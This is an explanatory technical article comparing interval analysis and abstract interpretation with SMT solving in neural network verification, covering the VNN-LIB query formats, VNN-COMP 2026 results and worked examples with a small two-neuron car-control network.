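# What neural network verifiers can state and prove: interval analysis and abstract interpretation compared with SMT solving

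## What a verifier is asked and the two ways of answering

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a written requirement and tries to prove or disprove that the network meets the requirement on all inputs in a stated set at once. Testing cannot prove this because it only samples the set. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which each of 84 pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit can brighten independently of the others, which allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different pictures in 64-bit arithmetic.

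Most verifiers come from universities. The annual VNN-COMP competition has compared them since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen entrants. The test problems include aircraft collision avoidance, malware detection and the control of power grids.

For verification, a network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adds a constant. A layer that does only this is a linear layer. In the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, each neuron then applies an activation function to the result. The most common choice in this field is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Introduction to Neural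 Network Verification*, a textbook (Albarghouthi, 2021), starts from about the smallest network possible, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which gives 7 at x = 3 and 0 at x = −2.

ReLU is linear on each side of zero. If we fix which side of zero each neuron's sum falls on, the whole network becomes a single linear formula, which is easy to reason about. But the number of ways to fix the sides doubles with every neuron added.

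### Properties, queries and verdicts

A property, or specification, is a statement about the network that should hold for every input in a stated set. Its general form is:

for all x, if P(x) then Q(x, f(x)).

Here x stands for the list of inputs. P, the precondition, specifies which inputs matter, and Q, the postcondition, is what must be true of them. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a collision-avoidance network for aircraft scores each possible manoeuvre, and the lowest score is the best. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own is fast, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. Robustness, the property researchers have studied most, has the same form. If a picture differs only slightly from a given picture of a dog, the network must still label it a dog.

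In both examples the postcondition mentions only the output, and many authors build that restriction into the definition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the verification problem with a postcondition Q(f(x)), which constrains only the output. Albarghouthi lets the postcondition mention the input variables too, which allows requirements such as f(x) ≤ 2x + 1, where the limit on the output depends on the input. A constraint that contains both input and output variables is an input-output relation.

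Verifiers usually work on the negation of the property. The property is false exactly when there is a counterexample, an x that satisfies P(x) and violates Q(x, f(x)). The query describes the counterexamples, and the verifier must determine whether any exist. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that users have to negate the property by hand when they write queries in VNN-LIB, the standard file format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the format's second version.

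If a counterexample exists, the query is satisfiable and the property is false. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable, and a verifier that shows this has proved the property. In an example from Albarghouthi, the function is x + 1, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The query is then x ≤ 0.1 and x + 1 > 1, which is satisfiable because x = 0.1 gives 1.1.

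A verifier may also return "unknown", which gives no information about the network, if it runs out of time or its calculation is inconclusive.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Neither implies the other. For example, a verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound but not complete.

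Two entrants in the 2026 competition illustrate unsoundness and incompleteness. SobolBox samples the network at many points, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports "unsatisfiable" if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, first searches for a counterexample and then calculates bounds guaranteed to contain the outputs. It reports a proof only if those bounds are tight enough to prove the property, and otherwise returns "unknown". This method is sound but incomplete, because the bounds may be too loose to prove a property that is true.

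The competition's scoring reflects the field's view that a wrong verdict is much worse than no verdict. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct answers earn.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it is given enough time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A complete verifier can therefore run for days without returning an answer.

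### Two approaches

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving, one of the two approaches compared here, decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. The verifier turns the network and the query into one such formula, and any solution is a counterexample. Researchers had tried SMT solvers on neural networks before *Reluplex*, but those tools could handle only very small ones, for instance a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex algorithm, the classic procedure for systems of linear inequalities, to treat ReLU as a constraint in its own right, so that the solver splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. They tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU neurons. It proved the property about distant aircraft for 41 of the networks, in about 110 hours of computing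 altogether, and timed out on the other four.

*AI2* brought the other approach to networks of realistic size a year after *Reluplex*. It uses abstract interpretation, a much older technique for analysing ordinary programs. Gehr and colleagues enclosed the whole set of inputs in a geometric shape and carried the shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it where necessary so that it always contained every value the network could produce. The family of shapes, such as boxes or the more flexible zonotopes, is called the abstract domain. Interval analysis is the simplest version, with one lower and one upper bound for each neuron. Here, "region-based analysis" refers to all of these methods. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) describes three possible outcomes. If the final shape lies entirely inside the set of allowed outputs, the property holds. If it lies entirely outside,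 the property fails. If it lies partly inside and partly outside, the result is inconclusive, because the part outside may contain only values that the network never produces.

Region-based analysis allowed that third outcome but could handle larger networks. AI2 proved robustness properties of image-recognition networks with 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks of 1,200 neurons or more, it took a few minutes to verify properties that took Reluplex hours.

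The two lines of work have since largely merged, so neither program is a guide to what a verifier can do now. The names of the two approaches are still useful, but mostly for describing individual techniques within a verifier. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that abstract interpretation gives up completeness to scale, and that recent variants regain it through branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each case, and splits the undecided ones again. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bound calculation with branch and bound. PyRAT, in third place, does the same with zonotopes. NeuralSAT, in fourth, takes its search procedure from SMT solvers and uses abstraction to rule out cases.

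### A car in a crosswind

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) provides an example for comparing the approaches, adapted from an older verification problem about a car on a straight road. The road is 6 units wide, so the car is safe as long as it stays within 3 units of the centre line. A crosswind pushes it sideways, and the wind speed can change by at most 1 unit per time step. The car's position sensor may be wrong by up to 0.25. At each step, a neural network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs f(x, y), the change to make in the car's sideways velocity.

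The theorem that Daggitt and colleagues wanted was that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives. Their proof needs one fact about the network:

for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25, |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The range for the readings is the half-width of the road plus the sensor error. The rest looks arbitrary but follows from the model's equations of motion. Let p be the car's current position and q its previous one. Over the last step the car moved by p − q. Over the next step it will move by the same amount, plus the change in velocity f(x, y), plus the change in wind d. Its next position is therefore

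2p − q + f(x, y) + d.

Now write r for the quantity in the property, f(x, y) + 2x − y, and substitute. The next position becomes

r + d − 2(x − p) + (y − q).

The differences x − p and y − q are sensor errors of at most 0.25 each. So the wind contributes at most 1 and the sensor at most 0.75, which leaves 1.25 of the available 3 for r. If the property holds, the car is still on the road at the next step, and the same argument applies to the step after that.

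A good controller cancels the car's drift, so the right output depends on the car's current and previous positions. The property therefore has to be an input-output relation, because a single range for f(x, y) across all readings would not express this dependence.

In their 2026 follow-up, Daggitt and colleagues keep the same bounds and explicitly split the proof into two parts. A verifier proves that the network satisfies the inequality. Separately, a person using a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) shows that any function satisfying it keeps the car on the road. This second part uses no other fact about the network, and they carried it out in four different proof assistants.

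The 2022 paper uses a network with over 20,000 nodes, a size it calls "complete overkill" for the task. The property becomes two queries, one for r too large and one for r too small. The SMT-based verifier Marabou answered both in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop.

Nobody can follow 20,000 nodes by hand, so here is a network with two hidden neurons that does the same job:

f(x, y) = ReLU(y − 2x) − ReLU(2x − y).

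This example is for teaching and appears in none of these papers. For readings x = 2 and y = 1, the first neuron receives −3 and outputs 0, the second receives 3 and outputs 3, and the network outputs −3. In general, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every number z, so f(x, y) is always y − 2x. Therefore f(x, y) + 2x − y is always exactly 0, far below the limit of 1.25. If a method cannot prove the property for this network, the cause is a limitation of the method.

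### Stating a property and proving it

A verifier can fail to prove a true property for different reasons. A user can state a property to a tool if the tool accepts it as input, and the tool can prove that property if its method is also precise enough.

AI2 could not take the car's property as written, because Gehr and colleagues built it to accept linear constraints on the outputs and this property also contains inputs. That restriction does not show whether carrying regions through a network could ever settle such a property. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues wrote that solvers based on abstract interpretation or interval arithmetic are unable to solve inequalities between inputs and outputs. This is a claim about the methods, so it needs different evidence from a claim about what one tool accepts. Elsewhere in the same paper, they distinguish a tool's query language from its solver. Marabou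 at the time could not express a property that applies a network to two inputs, and they attributed this to "a limitation of the query language", since the underlying solver deals only in variables and constraints and could have handled it.

*AI2* also gives a small example of the opposite case, a property that a tool accepts but cannot prove. Take the four input points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a function whose first output is twice the first coordinate minus the second. On these points that output is −1, 1, −1 and 2, so it is never below −2. But the smallest box around the four points also contains (0, 3), where the output would be −3, so an analysis with boxes cannot prove the property. With a zonotope in place of the box, the lower bound is exactly −2 and the proof succeeds.

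A verifier can fail to give an answer even when its input format can express the property and its method loses no precision. For example, one ACAS Xu property was that a certain network never advises a sharp turn when the aircraft are far apart in height. Katz and colleagues could state this property, and their solver, Reluplex, is complete, but it ran out of time. A more expressive query language would not have helped, because the search was too large.

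## Writing a requirement as a query

Before a verifier can prove a requirement, someone has to write it in a file the verifier can read. Whether this is possible depends mainly on which variables the requirement involves and whether they appear in the same inequality.

### Properties by form

Cordeiro and colleagues sort properties by subject instead. Geometric properties, such as robustness, concern small neighbourhoods of known data. Hyper-properties have to hold for any input, however far from the data. Domain-specific properties, such as the ACAS Xu rules, come from what the network's inputs and outputs represent. This classification helps in deciding what to require of a network, but it is unreliable for predicting which tools can accept the requirement. For example, the robustness of one network and the agreement of two networks on the same input are both geometric properties, but only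 robustness can be expressed in the older version of the standard file format.

The table below sorts properties by form. The examples use the two-neuron car network from the previous section, with readings x and y between −3.25 and 3.25. Every example is true because the network's output always equals y − 2x.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds on inputs and outputs | If x and y are between −1 and 1, then f(x, y) is between −3 and 3. |
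| And/or combinations of these | If x ≥ 1 and y ≤ 0, then f(x, y) ≤ −2; and if x ≤ −1 and y ≥ 0, then f(x, y) ≥ 2. |
| Linear input-output relation | −1.25 < f(x, y) + 2x − y < 1.25 |
| Nonlinear relation | x · f(x, y) ≤ x · y |
| Several inputs or several networks | If x ≤ x′, then f(x, y) ≥ f(x′, y). |
| Constraint on hidden neurons | The two hidden neurons are never both positive. |
| "For every … there is …" | For every x between −1 and 1, there is a y with f(x, y) = 0. |

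Most of these forms are used in practice. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) uses separate bounds for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and slows it for traffic. If the car's speed is between 0 and 50, the relative speed of the car ahead is between −50 and 50, and the distance is between 0 and 150, the network must output an acceleration between −3 and 1.

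Requirements for image classifiers use and/or combinations because the right label has to score higher than each of the others. They compare outputs with one another, without referring to the inputs. And/or combinations can also express limits that change in steps with the input, as in the table. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of this kind for learned database indexes, which are networks that predict where a record sits. It consists of pairs of intervals, where any input in the first interval must give an output in the second. With enough steps, a user can approximate a sloping limit such as f(x) ≤ 2x + 1, but never match it exactly.

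Another benchmark, LinearizeNN, needs the slope itself. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak used a set of linear models, each for its own region of inputs, to approximate a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They wanted to check that the network's output stays within a margin of the linear model's output in each region. In the power-grid benchmark, a network predicts how to run the grid, and the physical constraints on its answer are nonlinear, involving squares, sines and cosines.

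Monotonicity is one property that involves several inputs. For instance, a network that estimates how many rows a database query will return should not give a lower estimate for a larger input. For hidden neurons, Roy and colleagues mention users who want to constrain the code that one half of a network passes to the other. The last form in the table mixes the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", and no version of the standard format can express it in one query.

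### VNN-LIB 1.0

Demarchi and colleagues built VNN-LIB from two existing languages. The network goes into an ONNX file, a common format for moving trained networks between software packages. The query goes into a separate text file in the style of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. Version 1.0 allows one network per query, with one input array and one output array. By convention, the names of input variables start with X and those of output variables start with Y.

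The cruise-control query consists of six lines for the input bounds and one for the output:

```
(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

The operator comes first inside each pair of brackets, so this line means "Y₀ < −3 or Y₀ > 1". This is the negated property, that the acceleration is outside the permitted range.

VNN-LIB files get long because every input needs its own lines. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 inputs and 10 classes.

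A worse problem than length is that version 1.0 had no formal syntax (rules for which files are valid) and no formal semantics (rules for what a valid file means). Demarchi and colleagues require the variable names to match the names inside the ONNX file, whereas Roy and colleagues describe the X and Y convention. Demarchi and colleagues also allow two ways to number the entries of a multi-dimensional array. Each tool's developers wrote their own parser, the part of the program that reads the file, and according to Roy and colleagues this produced mutually incompatible variants of the language.

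Even the direction of a query could be misread. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output constraints as "safe zones" for the network's output. In the competition, the constraints describe counterexamples. A user who followed the first description and ran a competition tool on the file would be checking whether some allowed input gives a safe output, rather than whether all of them do.

The competition also adopted a standard form for queries, which Ladner and colleagues describe as disjunctions over conjunctions, in both the precondition and the postcondition. A conjunction is a list of constraints joined by "and", which defines one region, and a disjunction joins several regions by "or". A robustness query, for instance, has one box of inputs, followed by a list of ways to fail: the network outputs label 1, or label 2, and so on.

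This form suits region-based analysis well. *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, a guide to NNV, the verifier that came fifth in 2026, shows the procedure in a few lines of code. One command computes the set of possible outputs from the set of inputs, and another compares that output set with each output property. The second command doesn't receive the inputs, so the procedure has no natural way to check an inequality such as f(x) ≤ 2x + 1, which relates the output to the input.

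### Whether version 1.0 excluded input-output relations

The property in LinearizeNN depends on inputs and outputs together. Its developers added connections that copy the inputs into the network's output, and gave "the VNN-LIB limitation" as the reason. Ladner and colleagues seem to agree that the format was the obstacle, since they list linear arithmetic constraints among the things VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express.

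But there was no grammar to exclude constraints that relate inputs to outputs, and the published descriptions suggest that they were allowed. Demarchi and colleagues first define a property as a logical formula over the network's input and the outputs of all its layers, then narrow this to a precondition on inputs and a postcondition on outputs. For the file itself, however, they rely on SMT-LIB, where any variables can appear in the same inequality. Cordeiro and colleagues classify VNN-LIB as part of "quantifier-free linear real arithmetic", a standard fragment of SMT-LIB that includes inequalities like y ≤ 2x + 1. Their list of what the format cannot express includes several networks, hyper-properties and hidden neurons, but not input-output relations. Roy and colleagues note that version 2.0, which clearly allows these relations, has the same logical connectives, comparisons and arithmetic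 operations as version 1.0.

The "VNN-LIB limitation" therefore probably came from the tools' parsers and the competition's conventions. According to its documentation, *vnnlib*, a Python package for reading these files, should accept everything the competition's example parser accepted and more, which suggests that the example parser covered only part of the language. Stanley Bak, one of the two people behind LinearizeNN, wrote that example parser.

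The effect on users at the time was much the same, since a file that no tool reads is of little use. But if the parser is the only obstacle, a developer can fix the problem without changing the format, as long as the method behind the parser can handle the constraint.

The format does lack trigonometric functions, so the power-grid benchmark has to include sines and cosines in the network itself.

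### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt's *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (2025) introduced a draft of the new version in July. Two master's students, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, were writing it with help from the original Italian team. Daggitt's *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025) followed in December, and the paper by Roy and colleagues came out in May 2026.

A version 2.0 file starts with a version number, then declares one or more networks, then lists assertions. Here is the car's property from the previous section as a query, without the version line:

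```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -3.25) (<= X[0] 3.25)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -3.25) (<= X[1] 3.25)))
(assert (or
  (>= (- (+ Y[0] (* 2.0 X[0])) X[1])  1.25)
  (<= (- (+ Y[0] (* 2.0 X[0])) X[1]) -1.25)))
```

X[0] is the current sensor reading, X[1] is the previous one, and the long expression is f(x, y) + 2x − y. The last assertion contains an "or" because a counterexample can violate the limit at either end. If we put the two inequalities in separate files instead, we get two queries of the kind Marabou answered in 2022.

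The last assertion has inputs and outputs in the same inequality. Version 2.0 clearly allows this, because its arithmetic expressions can contain any declared variable, whether input, output or hidden.

The language is still small. It has "and", "or", six comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. It has no absolute value or "not", so the user (or a program) has to write out both cases, as above. Variables can be multiplied together to express polynomial relations, but there are no sines or cosines. Assertions cannot contain the quantifiers "for every" or "there is". The only quantifier is implied by the query as a whole, which is the question of whether there is an input that satisfies all the assertions.

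The network declaration describes only the network's inputs and outputs. The user links the name f to an ONNX file when starting the verifier, and the verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order. Users can therefore retrain or re-export the network without rewriting the query.

Declarations can also do several things that were impossible in version 1.0:

- A network can have several inputs and outputs, for instance a picture plus a list of facts about it.
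- The keyword `declare-hidden` gives a name to a value inside the network, so that assertions can mention it.
- A file can declare several networks. `equal-to` marks two declarations as the same network, for properties that compare two inputs, and `isomorphic-to` marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. With this information, a verifier can reuse what it learns about one copy when it analyses the other.

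Every variable has a number type, such as `float32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, although computers run it with rounding. The user explicitly permits this by choosing the type `real`, and accepts that the proof may not fully apply to the network as it runs.

Defining what a query means was difficult because part of the meaning is in the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, gives no mathematical definition. Roy and colleagues avoided this problem by listing what any network format has to supply, above all the function that each network computes, and defining queries relative to that list. They then wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof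 assistant, to check that the definitions fit together.

Few verifiers support every feature, so the standard also defines named fragments of the language and has each verifier list its capabilities in reply to a standard command. A developer can therefore adopt version 2.0 but declare that the tool takes only one network per query. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these replies automatically, so people looking for a tool can search them, for example by type of arithmetic.

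### Which verifiers accept version 2.0

Daggitt had hoped the new format would be adopted in time for the 2026 competition, and it largely was. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came with version 2.0 files and that tools could handle most of them. But the benchmarks also came with version 1.0 files, which the tools used whenever they encountered something they did not support. A good result in the regular track therefore does not show that a verifier can read the new format.

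The extended track is more informative. Four of its six benchmarks existed only in version 2.0: a nonlinear cruise-control problem, a problem with several kinds of input, and two variants of ACAS Xu, one about monotonicity and one about networks of the same structure. Each benchmark was worth at most 100 points, so we can use a tool's total to calculate the minimum number of benchmarks it scored on.

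| Verifier | Extended-track score | Version 2.0-only benchmarks it must have scored on |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 600 | all four |
| Vibecheck | 574 | all four |
| PyRAT | 478 | at least three |
| NNV | 271.3 | at least one |
| n2v | 178 | possibly none |
| CORA | 158 | two |

CORA's total is below 200, but it must have scored on both ACAS Xu variants because they were the only benchmarks it entered in this track. So by July 2026, at least five verifiers could handle some queries that version 1.0 cannot express. The scores are not evidence about hidden neurons, which do not appear in any of these benchmarks' names.

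PyRAT is the most interesting of these tools for input-output relations because it is region-based. Its developers say they extended it to the new format's more complex properties, and that its "relational" zonotopes, which track how values depend on one another, made this possible. This seems to conflict with the 2022 claim that methods of this kind cannot solve inequalities between inputs and outputs.

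SobolBox accepts only version 1.0. Agate reads version 2.0, but at the time of the competition its parser did not support strict inequalities, which appear when negation turns "at most" into "greater than". The cruise-control query above contains two, so Agate would have rejected it. The car's query contains none, because the original property was strict and negation made it non-strict.

### From physical units to network inputs

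So far, the car's network has received its sensor readings in the same units as the requirement. In practice, developers usually rescale inputs before training. Suppose that the car's developers had mapped readings from −3.25…3.25 to 0…1, so that the network receives

u = (x + 3.25) / 6.5 and v = (y + 3.25) / 6.5.

The query can mention only u and v. We have to solve for the readings, x = 6.5u − 3.25 and y = 6.5v − 3.25, and substitute them into the property. The condition |f + 2x − y| < 1.25 becomes

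|f(u, v) + 13u − 6.5v − 3.25| < 1.25, for u and v between 0 and 1.

This is the same requirement, but few engineers would recognise it or notice if 12 were written in place of 13. Rescaling would change only the bounds if the property had separate bounds, but in an input-output relation it also changes the coefficients.

A requirement is about quantities in the world, while the verifier handles only the numbers that enter and leave the network. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Writing the query requires converting between the two, which is often more complicated than rescaling.

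Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, give a small example. A user cares about two quantities, a₀ and a₁, but the network's inputs are their sum and their difference:

x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁.

The question is whether there are positive values of a₀ and a₁ for which the network's output y is positive. This is easy to write in SMT-LIB, where the user declares a₀ and a₁ as extra variables and adds the two equations. VNN-LIB does not allow extra variables. According to Daggitt and colleagues, this restriction is deliberate, because most verifiers rely on techniques from abstract interpretation to handle networks of useful size.

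So we have to get rid of a₀ and a₁ before writing the query. Adding the equations gives 2a₀ = x₀ + x₁, and subtracting them gives 2a₁ = x₀ − x₁. The query is then

0.5(x₀ + x₁) > 0, 0.5(x₀ − x₁) > 0 and y > 0.

For example, a₀ = 3 and a₁ = 1 correspond to the inputs 4 and 2, which satisfy the first two conditions.

The change of variables also changes the precondition from separate bounds on each quantity to inequalities that link the two inputs. If a₀ and a₁ both lie between 0 and 1, the possible inputs (x₀, x₁) form a tilted square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1) and area 2. The smallest box around it has area 4. If a tool accepts only boxes of inputs, half of the inputs it analyses can never occur, and a counterexample found among them would be meaningless.

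### Vehicle and CAISAR

Vehicle, the system that Daggitt and colleagues used for the car, automates this conversion. Users write requirements in a language that resembles ordinary mathematics, with "forall" and "exists", and can include the rescaling of inputs in the specification. Vehicle then produces the queries.

The conversion replaces each use of the network, such as f(a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁), with new variables for its inputs and outputs, and records equations setting the new inputs equal to the user's expressions. It then solves these equations for the user's variables and substitutes the results everywhere. If the same network occurs twice with inputs that must be equal, the conversion merges the two copies, because each additional copy can make verification much harder.

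Standard methods for solving linear equations become slow at scale because the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of variables, and even a small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Vehicle avoids most of this work by solving for whole arrays at once where it can. In tests on robustness and monotonicity with between 100 and 6,000 inputs, its running time grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. It converted all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second. When Daggitt and colleagues forced it to solve for every entry separately, the running time became impractical even for fairly small networks.

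The method fails if the equations do not determine the user's variables. If the network in the example received only the sum a₀ + a₁, there would be one equation for two unknowns, and the program would stop with an error. The algebra software must also be able to solve the equations. A linear solver can handle rescaling, but not an input that is the square of a physical quantity. Vehicle also rejects requirements that mix "for every" and "there is".

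The verifier's answers also need converting back. A verifier might report a counterexample at the inputs 4 and 2, which the user needs expressed as a₀ = 3 and a₁ = 1. According to *Verifying a specification* in Vehicle's documentation, Vehicle combines the verifier's answers to work out whether the original property holds and, if it doesn't, reconstructs a counterexample to it.

CAISAR is another specification platform, with a language based on WhyML, which comes from ordinary program verification. Daggitt and colleagues criticise it for allowing only limited transformations of inputs and only one use of one network per specification. The second criticism is out of date, because version 2.0 can turn properties of several networks into queries, whereas earlier versions only let users write them. The limit on input transformations matters more for requirements in physical units, and Vehicle's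 published method is more general in this respect.

CAISAR's advantage is the range of verifiers it works with. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both systems, write that Vehicle connects to far fewer tools and cannot make several of them work together. CAISAR has been able to write VNN-LIB files for nnenum and α,β-CROWN since 2023. It can also translate the ONNX network itself into SMT-LIB, so a user can give the same specification to both a specialised neural network verifier and a general-purpose SMT solver.

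## Carrying an input region through the network

An abstract domain needs only two rules to carry a region of inputs through a ReLU network, one for weighted sums and one for ReLU. Domains differ mainly in how much information they keep about how each neuron's value depends on the inputs.

The two-neuron car network will serve as the example:

f(x, y) = ReLU(y − 2x) − ReLU(2x − y), with x and y between −3.25 and 3.25.

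The property to prove is f(x, y) ≤ 10. It is true, because f(x, y) always equals y − 2x, which is at most 3.25 + 6.5 = 9.75.

### Intervals

In interval analysis, we find the largest possible value of a weighted sum by taking each input's upper bound where its weight is positive and its lower bound where its weight is negative. For the smallest value, we do the opposite. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) write this rule compactly in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. If the incoming values have midpoints m and can vary by r on either side, then a layer with weights W and constants b produces values with midpoints Wm + b that can vary by |W|r on either side, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so the bounds l and u become ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

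In the car network, both readings can differ from 0 by up to 3.25. The first neuron receives y − 2x, which can differ from 0 by up to 3.25 + 2 × 3.25 = 9.75, as can the second neuron's input, 2x − y. After ReLU, both neurons' values lie between 0 and 9.75. The output is the first minus the second, so its calculated range is [0 − 9.75, 9.75 − 0] = [−9.75, 9.75], which proves f ≤ 10.

This range is exactly right, but partly by luck. Interval analysis keeps nothing about how a neuron depends on the inputs, so it allows for both neurons being 9.75 at once, although in fact they are never both positive. That does no harm when the output layer subtracts one from the other. Suppose it added them instead:

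g(x, y) = ReLU(y − 2x) + ReLU(2x − y) = |y − 2x|.

The true range of g is 0 to 9.75, but interval analysis gives 0 to 19.5 and cannot prove g ≤ 10.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms, each ranging from −1 to 1. The car's readings are x = 3.25ε₁ and y = 3.25ε₂. Neurons can share noise terms, which lets the domain track how their values depend on each other and represent linear layers exactly. The first hidden neuron receives −6.5ε₁ + 3.25ε₂ and the second receives 6.5ε₁ − 3.25ε₂, so the verifier can calculate that the two always add up to 0.

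ReLU does lose something. AI2 handled it with a general-purpose zonotope operation that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, describe as slow and imprecise. Their own system, DeepZ, has a rule made for ReLU. Let z be the neuron's input, with bounds l and u. If z is never negative, the rule leaves it alone, and if z is never positive, the output is 0. The difficult case is an unstable neuron, whose input can have either sign. For those, the output is

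λz + μ + με, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here ε is a new noise term that covers the error. The formula describes a band of slope λ that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. Other slopes between 0 and 1 also give valid bands, but Singh and colleagues showed that the band with slope λ has the smallest area.

In the car network, l = −9.75 and u = 9.75 for both neurons, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 2.4375. Writing s for y − 2x, the two neurons become

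0.5s + 2.4375 + 2.4375ε₃ and −0.5s + 2.4375 + 2.4375ε₄.

When we add them, s cancels and we get the exact range of g, 0 to 9.75. When we subtract them, we get f = s + 2.4375(ε₃ − ε₄), which is bounded by −14.625 and 14.625. So the zonotope proves g ≤ 10 but not f ≤ 10, the reverse of the result with intervals.

This happens because the band extends below zero. At s = −9.75, it allows the first neuron's output to be as low as −4.875, although a ReLU output is never negative. A verifier can avoid the problem by running both analyses and keeping the tighter bounds for each neuron.

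The computation needed for the ReLU rule grows only in proportion to the number of noise terms. On a network for handwritten digits with 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved robustness in 97% of cases when every pixel was allowed to change by up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. DeepZ also rounds its coefficients outwards, so its proofs remain valid when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic.

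### Linear bounds

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019) introduced DeepPoly, the next system from Singh, Gehr and colleagues. DeepPoly instead gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, as well as an ordinary interval. According to Baader and colleagues, DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN, the method behind the α,β-CROWN verifier.

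For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is u(z − l)/(u − l). The two natural lower bounds are 0 and z. Keeping both gives a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) But the number of constraints can then grow exponentially with the depth of the network, so DeepPoly keeps only the lower bound that leaves the smaller area, which is 0 if u ≤ −l and z otherwise.

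Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats α as a number the verifier can tune for each neuron. α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes on graphics processors by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps to tighten the final bounds.

To bound an output, the verifier substitutes backwards through the network until only inputs are left. In the car network, the first neuron is at most 0.5s + 4.875 and the second is at least 0. So

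f(x, y) ≤ 0.5(y − 2x) + 4.875 ≤ 9.75,

and the property holds. For g, the two upper bounds 0.5s + 4.875 and −0.5s + 4.875 add up to 9.75, which is exact again.

The method's precision comes from the substitution. In an example from the DeepPoly paper, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each output is at most 2, so interval analysis bounds their sum by 4. The linear upper bounds on the outputs are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding them cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

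After the last substitution, the verifier has two linear functions of the inputs that bound the output from below and above. They approximate how the output depends on the inputs. This dependence matters for properties like the car's requirement |f + 2x − y| < 1.25.

### Star sets

A star set is a zonotope with extra constraints. In the definition of Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, it consists of all points

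c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c is the centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the numbers α₁ to αₘ satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If the inequalities only say that each α lies between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. A linear layer changes c and the v's but leaves the list alone. To cut a star along a flat boundary, the verifier adds one inequality to the list. To find the range of a value, it solves a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints.

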